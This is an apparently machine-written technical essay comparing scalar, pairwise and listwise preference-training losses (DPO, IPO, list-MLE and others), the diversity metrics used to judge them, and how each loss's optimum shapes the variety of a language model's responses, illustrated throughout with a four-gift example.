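# Listwise, pairwise and scalar preference objectives and the diversity of language model responses

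## Scores, pairs and lists: how preferences become a training signal

In preference training, developers train a language model to produce responses that people, or other models acting as judges, prefer. This stage usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The training signal can be a score for each response (a scalar or pointwise objective), a choice of the better of two responses (pairwise), or a ranking of several responses to the same prompt (listwise).

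Post-training tends to make responses better but also more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two post-trained versions of the open model Olmo 3 with their base model and found that their output was much less varied across 15 tasks. The form of the preference signal may cause part of such a loss, but so may the choices made alongside it, such as which responses the judges saw and how far training could move the model.

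### One prompt, four responses

Take the prompt "Suggest a gift for a friend who has just moved house" and four candidate responses:

- Give a potted fern.
- Buy them a houseplant.
- Give a small toolkit.
- Hire a moving van.

The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. These four responses are samples from it. In the standard pipeline, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, people compare two responses at a time and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every response a score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the reward model gives the fern 2.0, the houseplant 1.8, the toolkit 1.6 and the van −1.0, it predicts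 that the fern beats the houseplant in 55% of comparisons and the van in 95%.

Reinforcement learning uses these scores to update the policy. The policy produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. A penalty restrains the process by charging for distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start. The objective is

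$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* a response, *r* the reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and beta sets the price of that movement.

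Rafailov and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty in 2023. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it maintains diversity by preventing mode collapse, the concentration of probability on one or a few kinds of response. The second reason holds only for some values of beta. Suppose the four gifts were the only possible responses and the reference model gave each a probability of 25%. A policy that drops the van and splits its probability evenly among the other three has an average reward of 1.8 and a KL divergence of 0.29. A policy that always suggests the fern has a reward of 2.0 and a divergence of 1.39. With beta at 1, the varied policy scores higher after the penalty, 1.51 to 0.61. With beta at 0.1, the single answer scores higher, 1.86 to 1.77, although people prefer the fern to the houseplant only slightly more than half the time.

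### Three choices that share one vocabulary

The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise come from web search, where a system ranks documents for a query. *Learning to Rank* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2007) called methods that learn from pairs of documents the "pairwise approach" and proposed learning from whole lists instead. *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) set out all three categories. Pointwise methods predict a value or class for each document alone, pairwise methods classify pairs, and listwise methods compare a whole predicted list with the correct one. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applied these categories to language models, treating the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents.

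The analogy is limited because a search engine orders documents that already exist, and a better loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) doesn't change them. Training a language model on the same loss, however, changes how often it produces each response. Xia and colleagues report that listwise methods usually ranked documents better than the alternatives, but we can't infer from this how varied a language model's responses will be.

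For language models, the same three words can describe how judges give their opinions, the loss, or how the reward reaches the policy. Developers can mix these choices freely. In the standard pipeline above, people compare pairs of responses, a pairwise loss is used to train a scoring model on those comparisons, and the policy learns from the single score the model gives each response.

InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, was trained using lists, pairs and scores in turn. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. They split each ranking into all its pairs (six for four responses, 36 for nine) and trained a reward model on them. The reward model then gave each response a single score for reinforcement learning. The grouping into lists still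 mattered, because comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by keeping each prompt's comparisons together.

Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, had a reward model compare every pair, and averaged each response's chances of winning into a score between 0 and 1. They then used these scores to train the policy directly, without a separate reinforcement learning step, and tried pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, also trains the policy directly, using pairs. In such methods, the loss determines whether the policy learns from preferences as scores, pairs or lists.

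Scores can record how much better one response is than another, and this information is lost when only their order is used. Liu and colleagues point out that a loss based on rank order treats the scores 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the first list has a clear winner and the second is close to a three-way tie. A hard label records only the order, while a soft label records by how much or how often a response won. Any of the three forms of loss can in principle use soft labels, so an experiment that changes both the form of loss and the type of label cannot show which of them mattered.

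*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in production, describes two reward models trained on the same preference data. One scores a single response, and the other compares two responses and predicts which is preferred. The paper calls the first model pointwise, which can mislead, because its loss depends on the difference between the scores of two responses. The model is therefore pairwise in training and pointwise only in use. Its scores guide the reinforcement learning, and both models are used for evaluation.

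Comparison also helps judges whose task is to give scores. *MENLO* (2025), a study of native-like quality in 47 languages, found that language models scored responses more reliably when they saw two side by side, with gains of up to 18% in preference accuracy over scoring one at a time. Scores can also become relative again when they are used in training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each one's score with the others'. A response with a score of 1.8 becomes more likely if the rest of its group scored lower, and less likely if the rest scored higher.

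### Whose diversity, and diversity of what

Output diversity is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ, while preference diversity is how much people differ in the responses they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

People's preferences can vary when a model's responses don't, and the reverse is also possible. Everybody might agree that the fern and the toolkit are equally good gifts, so preferences hardly vary, but a good model could still suggest either. Or half of all people might prefer plants and half toolkits, while the model suggests a fern every time. Karouzos and colleagues make a related distinction between statistical spread and the presence of different perspectives. A model could produce highly varied text and still have dropped a viewpoint altogether.

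A model can lose diversity harmlessly by giving fewer wrong answers, as when it stops suggesting a moving van to someone who has already moved. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all responses and once over only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, less than 10% of the loss of diversity remained when they looked only at correct programs. On IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as those about format, 83% remained. The same drop in overall diversity can thus reflect fewer wrong answers on one task but less variety among correct ones on another.

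### How researchers measure output diversity

The **distinct n-grams** measure divides the number of different n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) in a set of responses by the total number. Counting single words, the fern and toolkit responses use six different words out of eight, while the fern and houseplant responses use seven out of eight, so two plants are scored as more varied than a plant and a toolkit. The same error occurs with real models. On story-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a length-corrected version of the measure rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished reasoning model, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Word counts are also a poor way to tell moderately varied sets from highly varied ones. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), they were already close to their maximum in sets that a language model judge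 placed only at level 2 or 3 out of five.

**Embedding distance.** An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and responses with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of diversity is the average cosine distance over all pairs of responses, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. If the two plants have the same direction and the toolkit and the van are each at right angles to all the others, five of the six pairs have distance 1 and the average is 0.83. Sets with different numbers of distinct ideas can have the same average. Two pairs of duplicates, with nothing in common between the pairs, average 0.67, and so do four different responses that are each 0.67 from the others.

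**Vendi score.** Friedman and Dieng proposed this measure in *The Vendi Score* (2022) as an effective number of dissimilar items. The calculation starts from a table of similarities between all responses, divides it by the number of responses, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

and it runs, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) sets out, from 1 for identical items to the number of items when none resembles another. The two sets with the same average distance now separate: the duplicates score 2.0 and the four different responses 3.46. The four gifts score 2.83, a little under 3 because a plant appears twice.

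*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that the absolute value of the Vendi score depends on the embedding model, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. Comparisons within one study look safer, since the main conclusions of *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) held under five different embedding models. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the score matched the majority view of human annotators 87% of the time, although this was on sets of research proposals that had all passed a basic quality check.

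The Vendi Score gives little weight to rare responses. A set of fifteen fern responses and one toolkit response scores only 1.26, even though it contains two ideas. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that give rare items more weight and recommends them for measuring diversity. The variant of order 0.5 gives the same set a score of 1.48.

**Entropy** measures how evenly probability spreads over the possible outcomes. Entropy over exact wordings can be high merely because a model phrases one idea in many ways. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) avoids this by using a language model to group responses that mean the same and computing entropy over the groups. The four gifts form groups of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.04 out of a possible 1.39. A simpler measure, which *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language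 Models* (2026) takes from the benchmark NoveltyBench, divides the number of groups by the number of responses and gives 3/4. It ignores the size of the groups. Eight ferns and eight toolkits get the same 2/16 as fifteen ferns and one toolkit, whereas the entropy is 0.69 for the first set and 0.23 for the second. Neither measure accounts for how different the groups are from each other, and both depend on the judge that groups the responses.

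**Pass@k**, used for tasks with checkable answers, is the chance that at least one of *k* responses is correct. Unlike the measures so far, it gives no credit for variety among wrong answers. Two models that each get half their answers right can have different pass@4 scores. If the first has an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every problem, its pass@4 is about 94%. If the second always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@4 is 50%. The first model scores higher because its attempts at the same problem vary between wrong and right. But pass@k does not count different correct solutions, so sixteen copies of one right answer get the maximum score. It also saturates on easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found a pass@16 of 94 to 97% for every model, although accuracy on a single attempt ranged from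 about 50% to 93%.

### What else changes with the form

Switching from pairs to lists usually changes the amount of data as well as the loss. A list of eight responses contains more information than one pair, and Liu and colleagues found that even pairwise losses did better when they used every pair from the list. If an experiment gave the pairwise method two responses and the listwise method eight, the effect of the extra data could be mistaken for an effect of the loss. Liu and colleagues avoided this by giving every loss the same eight responses. But they were aiming for quality, and from each run they kept the version of the model that won most often against the example responses, regardless of how varied its own responses were.

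The training data can matter as much as the method. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 models trained through the same sequence of stages lost diversity at different points depending on the data. A clean test of how the form of the objective affects diversity would therefore keep the starting model, candidate responses, labels and beta the same, change only the loss, and measure diversity among the good responses.

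## What each loss asks of the second-best response

Some losses keep falling as the gap between the best and second-best responses grows, while others reach their minimum at a finite gap. The difference matters for any model that should be able to give several good answers. In the gift example, a loss of the first kind can push the houseplant's probability toward zero, even though the houseplant loses to the fern in only 55% of comparisons. Simple calculus can show which kind a loss is before a model is trained.

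### The implicit reward

Every loss below scores a response by how much more likely the policy has become to produce it. Rafailov and colleagues derived this score from the objective that weighs average reward against the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes that objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where *Z(x)* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

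$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when a loss compares responses. The other term, computed for the policy in training, is the implicit reward of response *i*:

$$s_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward is 0 for a response whose probability has not changed, positive for one that has become more likely and negative for one that has become less likely. When beta is small, small differences in implicit reward correspond to very large differences in probability. At a beta of 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues used, doubling a response's probability adds only 0.035 to its implicit reward, and adding 1 requires multiplying the probability by about 485 million.

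### Scalar losses

Give each response a label ψ between 0 and 1, such as its average chance of beating the other candidates. The squared-error loss is

$$\sum_i(\psi_i-s_i)^2$$

and it reaches zero when every implicit reward equals its label. The sigmoid cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_i\big[\psi_i\log\sigma(s_i)+(1-\psi_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i))\big]$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its minimum lies where σ(s) equals the label, so a response labeled 0.5 keeps the probability it had in the reference model, a better one gains and a worse one loses. The two losses differ most at the extremes. A label of 1 gives a target of 1 under squared error. Under sigmoid cross-entropy it gives no finite target at all, because σ never reaches 1.

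### Pairwise losses

The logistic loss adds up one term for every pair in which response *i* has the higher label:

$$\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

With two responses, this is the DPO loss. Each term is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the winner beats the loser, with implicit rewards as the scores. Rafailov and colleagues also derived the gradient of this loss. A training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight of σ(s_loser − s_winner). This weight is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.007 when the winner leads by 5, and it never reaches zero.

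The hinge loss replaces each term with max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j)), which is zero once the winner's score is at least 1 higher than the loser's, so training on the pair then has no effect.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed a third pairwise loss, identity preference optimization (IPO):

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

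Here *w* marks the winner, *l* the loser, and τ is the weight of the KL penalty, called beta elsewhere. The logarithm measures how much the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has grown since training began. The loss grows as this logarithm moves above or below 1/(2τ). With τ at 0.05, the ratio should grow by a factor of about 22,000.

### Listwise losses

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For *K* responses numbered in order of rank, the probability of the ranking is

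$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

With the reward model's scores for the four gifts (2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and −1.0), the fern comes first with probability 39%. The houseplant then comes first among the remaining three with probability 53%, and the toolkit beats the van with probability 93%. Multiplying these gives the full ranking a probability of about 20%, so people would rank the gifts in some other order about four times out of five.

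With two responses, the product has a single factor, e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)), which equals σ(s₁ − s₂). This is the Bradley-Terry model, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes.

The list-MLE (maximum likelihood estimation) loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the *Z(x)* term cancels at every stage of the product, so the implicit reward works for rankings as well as for pairs. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes this use of Plackett-Luce as a common way to extend preference training to ranked lists.

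The softmax cross-entropy loss goes back to ListNet, the method Cao and colleagues proposed for web search. It uses only the first of the Plackett-Luce choices, but it uses the labels as well as their order:

$$-\sum_i\frac{\psi_i}{\sum_j\psi_j}\,\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The first fraction is the response's share of the total label, and the second is its chance of coming first according to the implicit rewards. The loss is smallest when the two fractions are equal for every response.

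LambdaLoss, on which Liu and colleagues based the method they recommend, is the logistic pair loss with a weight on each pair:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\Big|\frac{1}{\log(1+\mathrm{rank}_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\mathrm{rank}_j)}\Big|$$

The ranks come from the policy's current implicit rewards, so the weight on a pair depends on where both responses rank among all the candidates. The loss therefore counts as listwise even though it is a sum over pairs. For the same difference in labels, a pair in ranks 1 and 2 gets nearly three times the weight of a pair in ranks 2 and 3, so the loss pushes hardest to separate the best response from the second-best.

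### Which losses have a finite target

Suppose that a share *p* of judges prefer the first of two responses, and let *g* be the gap s₁ − s₂. The logistic loss, averaged over the judges, is

$$-p\log\sigma(g)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-g)$$

The DPO loss has a finite target for the gap g when it is trained on win probabilities. Its slope is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p, at a gap of log(p/(1 − p)). If 55% of judges prefer the fern to the houseplant, the target is 0.2, which is the difference between their scores in the reward model.

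A hard label sets *p* to 1. Because σ(g) is below 1 for any finite gap, the slope is always negative and a wider gap always lowers the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that the best policy then gives the loser zero probability, no matter how strong the KL penalty is. They added that this can happen even when people disagree about which response is better. If 80% of people prefer one response, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and a single judge's label can't record any disagreement.

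Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved a version of this for whole datasets. They assumed that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set the probability of each response freely. Every policy that minimizes the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every pair. Beta affects how fast training approaches that limit but doesn't change the limit. Fisch and colleagues argue that real data come close to these assumptions, since most pairs have only one or a few labels and the model has billions of parameters.

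List-MLE has the same property. Each factor in the Plackett-Luce product rises toward 1 as a response moves further ahead of those ranked below it, so training on a single ranking of the gifts widens every gap without limit, including the houseplant's lead over the toolkit and the fern's lead over the houseplant. In the limit, the fern holds all the probability that the four gifts share.

Adding comparisons doesn't stop DPO from concentrating on one response if the comparisons all agree on the ranking. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with a uniform reference policy, three possible responses and one hard label for each pair: *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put practically all the probability on *a* at every strength of the KL penalty they tried, even though *b* had won one of its two comparisons. IPO kept the probability spread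 across the responses when the penalty was strong.

If several people rank the gifts and each gift sometimes finishes above each of the others, list-MLE reaches its minimum at finite scores, just as the logistic loss does when judges disagree about a pair. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* allows for uncertainty when the data contain only one ranking by adding a correction for the worst possible ranking of the same candidates, which is the policy's own order reversed. The correction grows as the scores move apart, because the reversed ranking becomes less likely under the model.

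The softmax loss is the clearest example of how labels can matter more than the form of the loss. With labels of 0.55 and 0.45, it stops widening the gap at 0.2, as the logistic loss does with the same win probability. With labels of 1 and 0, it widens the gap without limit. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *COS-DPO* that the ListNet loss is the DPO loss on pairs with binary labels, so the DPO loss does the same with those labels.

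Squared error, the hinge loss and IPO stop pushing at a finite value with either kind of label, because of their shape. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains the intuition for IPO: its objective rewards the policy with a probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no ceiling and can outweigh the KL term. But with one hard label per pair, IPO has the same target, 1/(2τ), for the fern over the houseplant as for the fern over the van. The targets differ only when each pair has many judgments. For a pair taken alone, the target is then (2p − 1)/(2τ), which is small when p is 55% and nearly the full 1/(2τ) when p is 95%.

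The distinction between hard and soft labels is therefore more important than the one between pairs and lists, and it applies to both. An unlimited target sets the direction in which training moves the policy, but training may end long before the policy gets there. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suspect that the standard pipeline benefits from a similar shortfall. Its separate reward model usually fails to fit hard labels perfectly, so its scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

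### The case against reducing lists to pairs

Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* that the problem is the use of pairs itself. They work on image generators, where datasets often contain many images for one prompt. They object that methods that cut these lists into pairs discard the remaining candidates and the size of the difference in reward, and that the logistic loss sets no finite target. They add that a strong image that loses one noisy comparison can lose probability even though it is better than most of the list.

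Their alternative, Diffusion LAIR, starts from reward scores for all *N* candidates. A softmax with an adjustable temperature turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and subtracting 1/*N* from each share gives a weight *w* that is positive for better candidates and negative for worse ones. The loss is

$$-\sum_i w_i s_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

where *s* is the implicit reward, which for an image generator they approximate by how much better than the reference model it removes noise from the image. The first term favors candidates with positive weights. The second penalizes any large implicit reward, and λ sets how strongly. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimum

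$$s_i^*=\frac{N}{2\lambda}\,w_i$$

So every candidate has a finite target, and the targets preserve the order of the rewards and some of their spacing. For the scores of the four gifts at a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.14 for the fern, 0.07 for the houseplant, 0.01 for the toolkit and −0.23 for the van.

The formula also applies to two candidates. If their softmax shares are *p* and 1 − *p*, the target gap is (2p − 1)/λ, which is finite and depends on how close the shares are. The quadratic penalty makes the gap finite. Without it, the loss would be linear in each implicit reward and would decrease without bound for any number of candidates. List-MLE uses the whole list but has no finite target on a single ranking.

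Pairs can keep the size of a difference too. Fisch and colleagues trained on pairs with this loss:

$$\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-(s_1-s_2)\big)^2$$

This loss trains the gap in implicit reward between two responses to equal the gap in their reward model scores, so the fern's implicit reward should be 0.2 higher than the houseplant's and 3.0 higher than the van's. Applying the loss to every pair in a list recovers all the scores, except for the same constant added to each.

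Only the argument's point about noise holds up. If the houseplant appears in just one comparison, which it lost to the fern, DPO can't learn that the houseplant is a good gift. More comparisons or a good reward model would supply that information. Lists are a convenient way to collect it, but a loss won't necessarily use it. As the temperature in Diffusion LAIR approaches zero, the fern's weight approaches 0.75 and the other three all approach −0.25, so the second-best gift has the same target as the moving van. With λ fixed, the winner's lead also grows with the length of the list, and is fifteen times as large for thirty candidates as for two. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting λ to the size of the list. They also tested groups of two, and quality fell only modestly.

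### Two lists with the same order

Liu and colleagues' two example lists, a clear ranking (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and a near-tie (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), show how much the losses differ in practice. Dividing a target gap in implicit reward by beta and exponentiating the result gives a ratio of probabilities. Under softmax cross-entropy, the best response in the first list should lead the second-best by log(0.99/0.50), or 0.68. At a beta of 0.05, this is a gap of 13.7 in log-probability, or a factor of about 860,000. In the second list, the factor is (0.51/0.50)^20, or about 1.5.

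The table shows the same calculation for every loss, with τ also set to 0.05 for IPO. The pairwise losses and list-MLE use only the order of the responses.

| Loss | Gain of the best response on the second: labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 18,000 | 1.2 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 8 × 10³⁹ | 2.2 |
| Logistic, on all pairs | no limit | no limit |
| Hinge, on all pairs | at least 485 million | at least 485 million |
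| IPO, on all pairs | 790 | 790 |
| List-MLE | no limit | no limit |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 860,000 | 1.5 |
| LambdaLoss | no limit | no limit |

IPO's figure is lower than the 22,000 for a single pair because its three targets conflict. The first response can't lead the second and third by the same amount if the second must also lead the third, so minimizing the loss produces a compromise.

LambdaLoss uses the label values, but only to set how strongly it separates each pair. When the candidates hold the same ranks in both lists, the weight on the top pair is about 58 times larger in the first list than in the second. The near-tied responses separate more slowly, but the loss doesn't stop them from separating eventually. When two labels are exactly equal, the logistic loss and LambdaLoss leave out the pair, the softmax loss keeps the two responses in the ratio they had in the reference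 model, and List-MLE still requires an order.

Under squared error or softmax cross-entropy, the policy can keep producing all three responses in the second list, which are almost equal in quality. The first list is worse for diversity. Its second-best response wins half of its comparisons, but if the reference model produced the top two equally often, the policy at the softmax target would produce the second-best once for every 860,000 times it produced the best. A finite target can therefore still put almost all the probability on one response. Much of this imbalance comes from beta. Ren and colleagues proved that multiplying beta by some number divides the policy's distance from the starting model, measured in scores or log-probabilities, by the same number. Raising beta from 0.05 to 0.5 therefore cuts the factor from 860,000 to about 4.

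All of these factors describe change relative to the reference model, so a response that the reference model strongly favored can remain the more likely one even after training lowers its relative probability. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat this as a defect, since a policy can lower the DPO loss and still prefer the response that people liked less. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives the same result for IPO. If the reference model favored the loser by more than the target gap, a policy with zero loss still ranks the two responses in the wrong order. At a τ of 0.05, this happens when the reference model favored the loser by more than 22,000 to 1. A short response can easily be that much more likely than a long one, because every extra word lowers the probability of a text.

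### Responses outside the list

The pairwise and listwise losses above depend only on differences between implicit rewards. If the probability of every listed response falls by the same proportion, these differences and the loss don't change. The removed probability must go to responses outside the list.

When a policy is trained on only the fern and the houseplant, with a 55% win probability for the fern, a beta of 1 and a reference model that gives each of the four gifts 25%, very different policies minimize the logistic loss. One gives the fern 27.5%, the houseplant 22.5% and the other two gifts 25% each. Another gives the fern 5.5%, the houseplant 4.5% and the moving van 90%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the same problem for IPO. Its best policy is unique if the data cover every response the policy can produce, but if they leave out even one of three possible responses, infinitely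 many policies are equally good. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) concludes that both DPO and IPO control the ratio between the probabilities of two responses without keeping either probability close to its value in the reference model. A language model can produce so many texts that the data always leave most of them uncovered.

With hard labels, the range of equally good policies is even wider. Fisch and colleagues showed that it includes policies that give almost no probability to any winning response, as long as the losing responses get even less. They also analyzed DPO in a toy model that picks each word independently, where training on two responses of equal length moves probability away from the winner and toward strings that repeat a word found more often in the winner than in the loser. If "Give a potted fern" wins over "Buy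 them a houseplant", one such string is "fern fern fern fern".

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses, and they found it under very simple conditions. They trained three language models of one to eight billion parameters with DPO on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the responses were single words such as "Yes", "No" and "Never". The probability of the preferred response fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the average probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, while "Yes" became more likely.

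This happens because the network stores a vector for each word, and a training step moves its internal state toward the winner's vector and away from the loser's. "No" and "Never" are both negative and have much else in common. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction may match a third word better than it matches "No". The more similar the network's representations of the two responses are, the more the winner's probability tends to fall. A pair like the fern and the houseplant may therefore be riskier to train on than the fern and the van.

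Some displacement is harmless, as when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes", but in other cases it defeats the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations in the network prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred responses. Replacing DPO with IPO in the one-word experiments produced similar displacement, so a finite target for the gap does not prevent it.

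Longer lists leave the same freedom. A list of eight candidates fixes seven differences but not the group's overall level. The two scalar losses do fix the level, because they give each response its own target. The quadratic penalty in Diffusion LAIR also fixes it. Under squared error, every response with a positive label should become more likely than it was in the reference model. At a beta of 0.05, a label of 0.99 requires the response's probability to rise by a factor of about 400 million, which is possible only if the response was already extremely unlikely. Most long responses are that unlikely, but a gift that starts at 25% is not. Even a scalar loss doesn't determine how the remaining probability is divided among responses outside the list. If the list includes the fern and the houseplant but no toolkit, whether the policy keeps suggesting toolkits depends on how the network generalizes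 from plants.

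## Why the three objectives can share one optimum, and why it is narrow

If everyone's choices follow one underlying reward, developers can recover it from scores, pairs or lists, given enough of the right data. Maximizing the KL-penalized objective then gives the same policy in all three cases. At the values of beta that developers usually choose, that policy puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

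### One reward, one policy

Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The second form comes from writing *r* as β log exp(r/β) and merging the logarithms. π\* is the reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by *Z(x)*. Since *Z(x)* doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, π\* is the single best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) therefore describes this kind of training as matching a target distribution.

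In the four-gift example, the reference model gives each gift a 25% chance. At a beta of 1, the best policy suggests the fern 39% of the time, the houseplant 32%, the toolkit 26% and the van 2%. At a beta of 0.1, it suggests the fern 87% of the time, the houseplant 12%, the toolkit 1.6%, and the van in less than one in a trillion responses.

The formula depends only on the differences between rewards, which each kind of feedback can supply. In pairwise comparisons, people prefer the fern to the houseplant 55% of the time, so the difference in reward is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In lists that follow the Plackett-Luce model, people rank the fern first 39% of the time and the houseplant first 32% of the time, and log(0.39/0.32) is also about 0.2. Fitting whole rankings by maximum likelihood leads to the same rewards, because the true rewards make the observed rankings most probable on average.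 If scalar scores are calibrated, their differences equal the differences in reward. Any of these methods may add a constant to all the rewards for a prompt, but *Z(x)* cancels it.

Few scores are calibrated in this sense. The average win rates that Liu and colleagues used as labels would be 0.70 for the fern and 0.65 for the houseplant, a gap of 0.05, whereas the true rewards differ by 0.2. With these win rates as rewards and a beta of 0.1, the fern would be 1.7 times as likely as the houseplant, compared with 7.4 times under the true rewards. The scalar method would look better for diversity here only because win rates compress the scale. A lower beta would undo the difference for this pair.

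The shared optimum also needs several judgments per comparison, since a single hard label gives the logistic loss no finite target. The comparisons must link all the responses, either directly or through other responses. If people compare the fern only with the houseplant and the toolkit only with the van, their judgments don't determine how the fern ranks against the toolkit. Finally, the policy must be able to represent any distribution, and training must find the best one.

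Yang and colleagues add a condition on the reference model. They argue that DPO and the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), optimize equivalent objectives only if every pair of a winner *w* and a loser *l* satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

For the fern and the houseplant at a beta of 0.1, the right-hand side is −2. If the reference model suggested the houseplant more than 7.4 times as often as the fern, the condition fails and the best policy still favors the houseplant.

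With unlimited data, however, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy on both sides of this threshold. Yang and colleagues' own formula for the RLHF optimum adds the reward difference divided by beta to the reference model's log ratio, and DPO trained on the true win probabilities reaches its minimum at the same point. Both methods leave the houseplant ahead. The threshold is where their shared policy stops agreeing with the majority.

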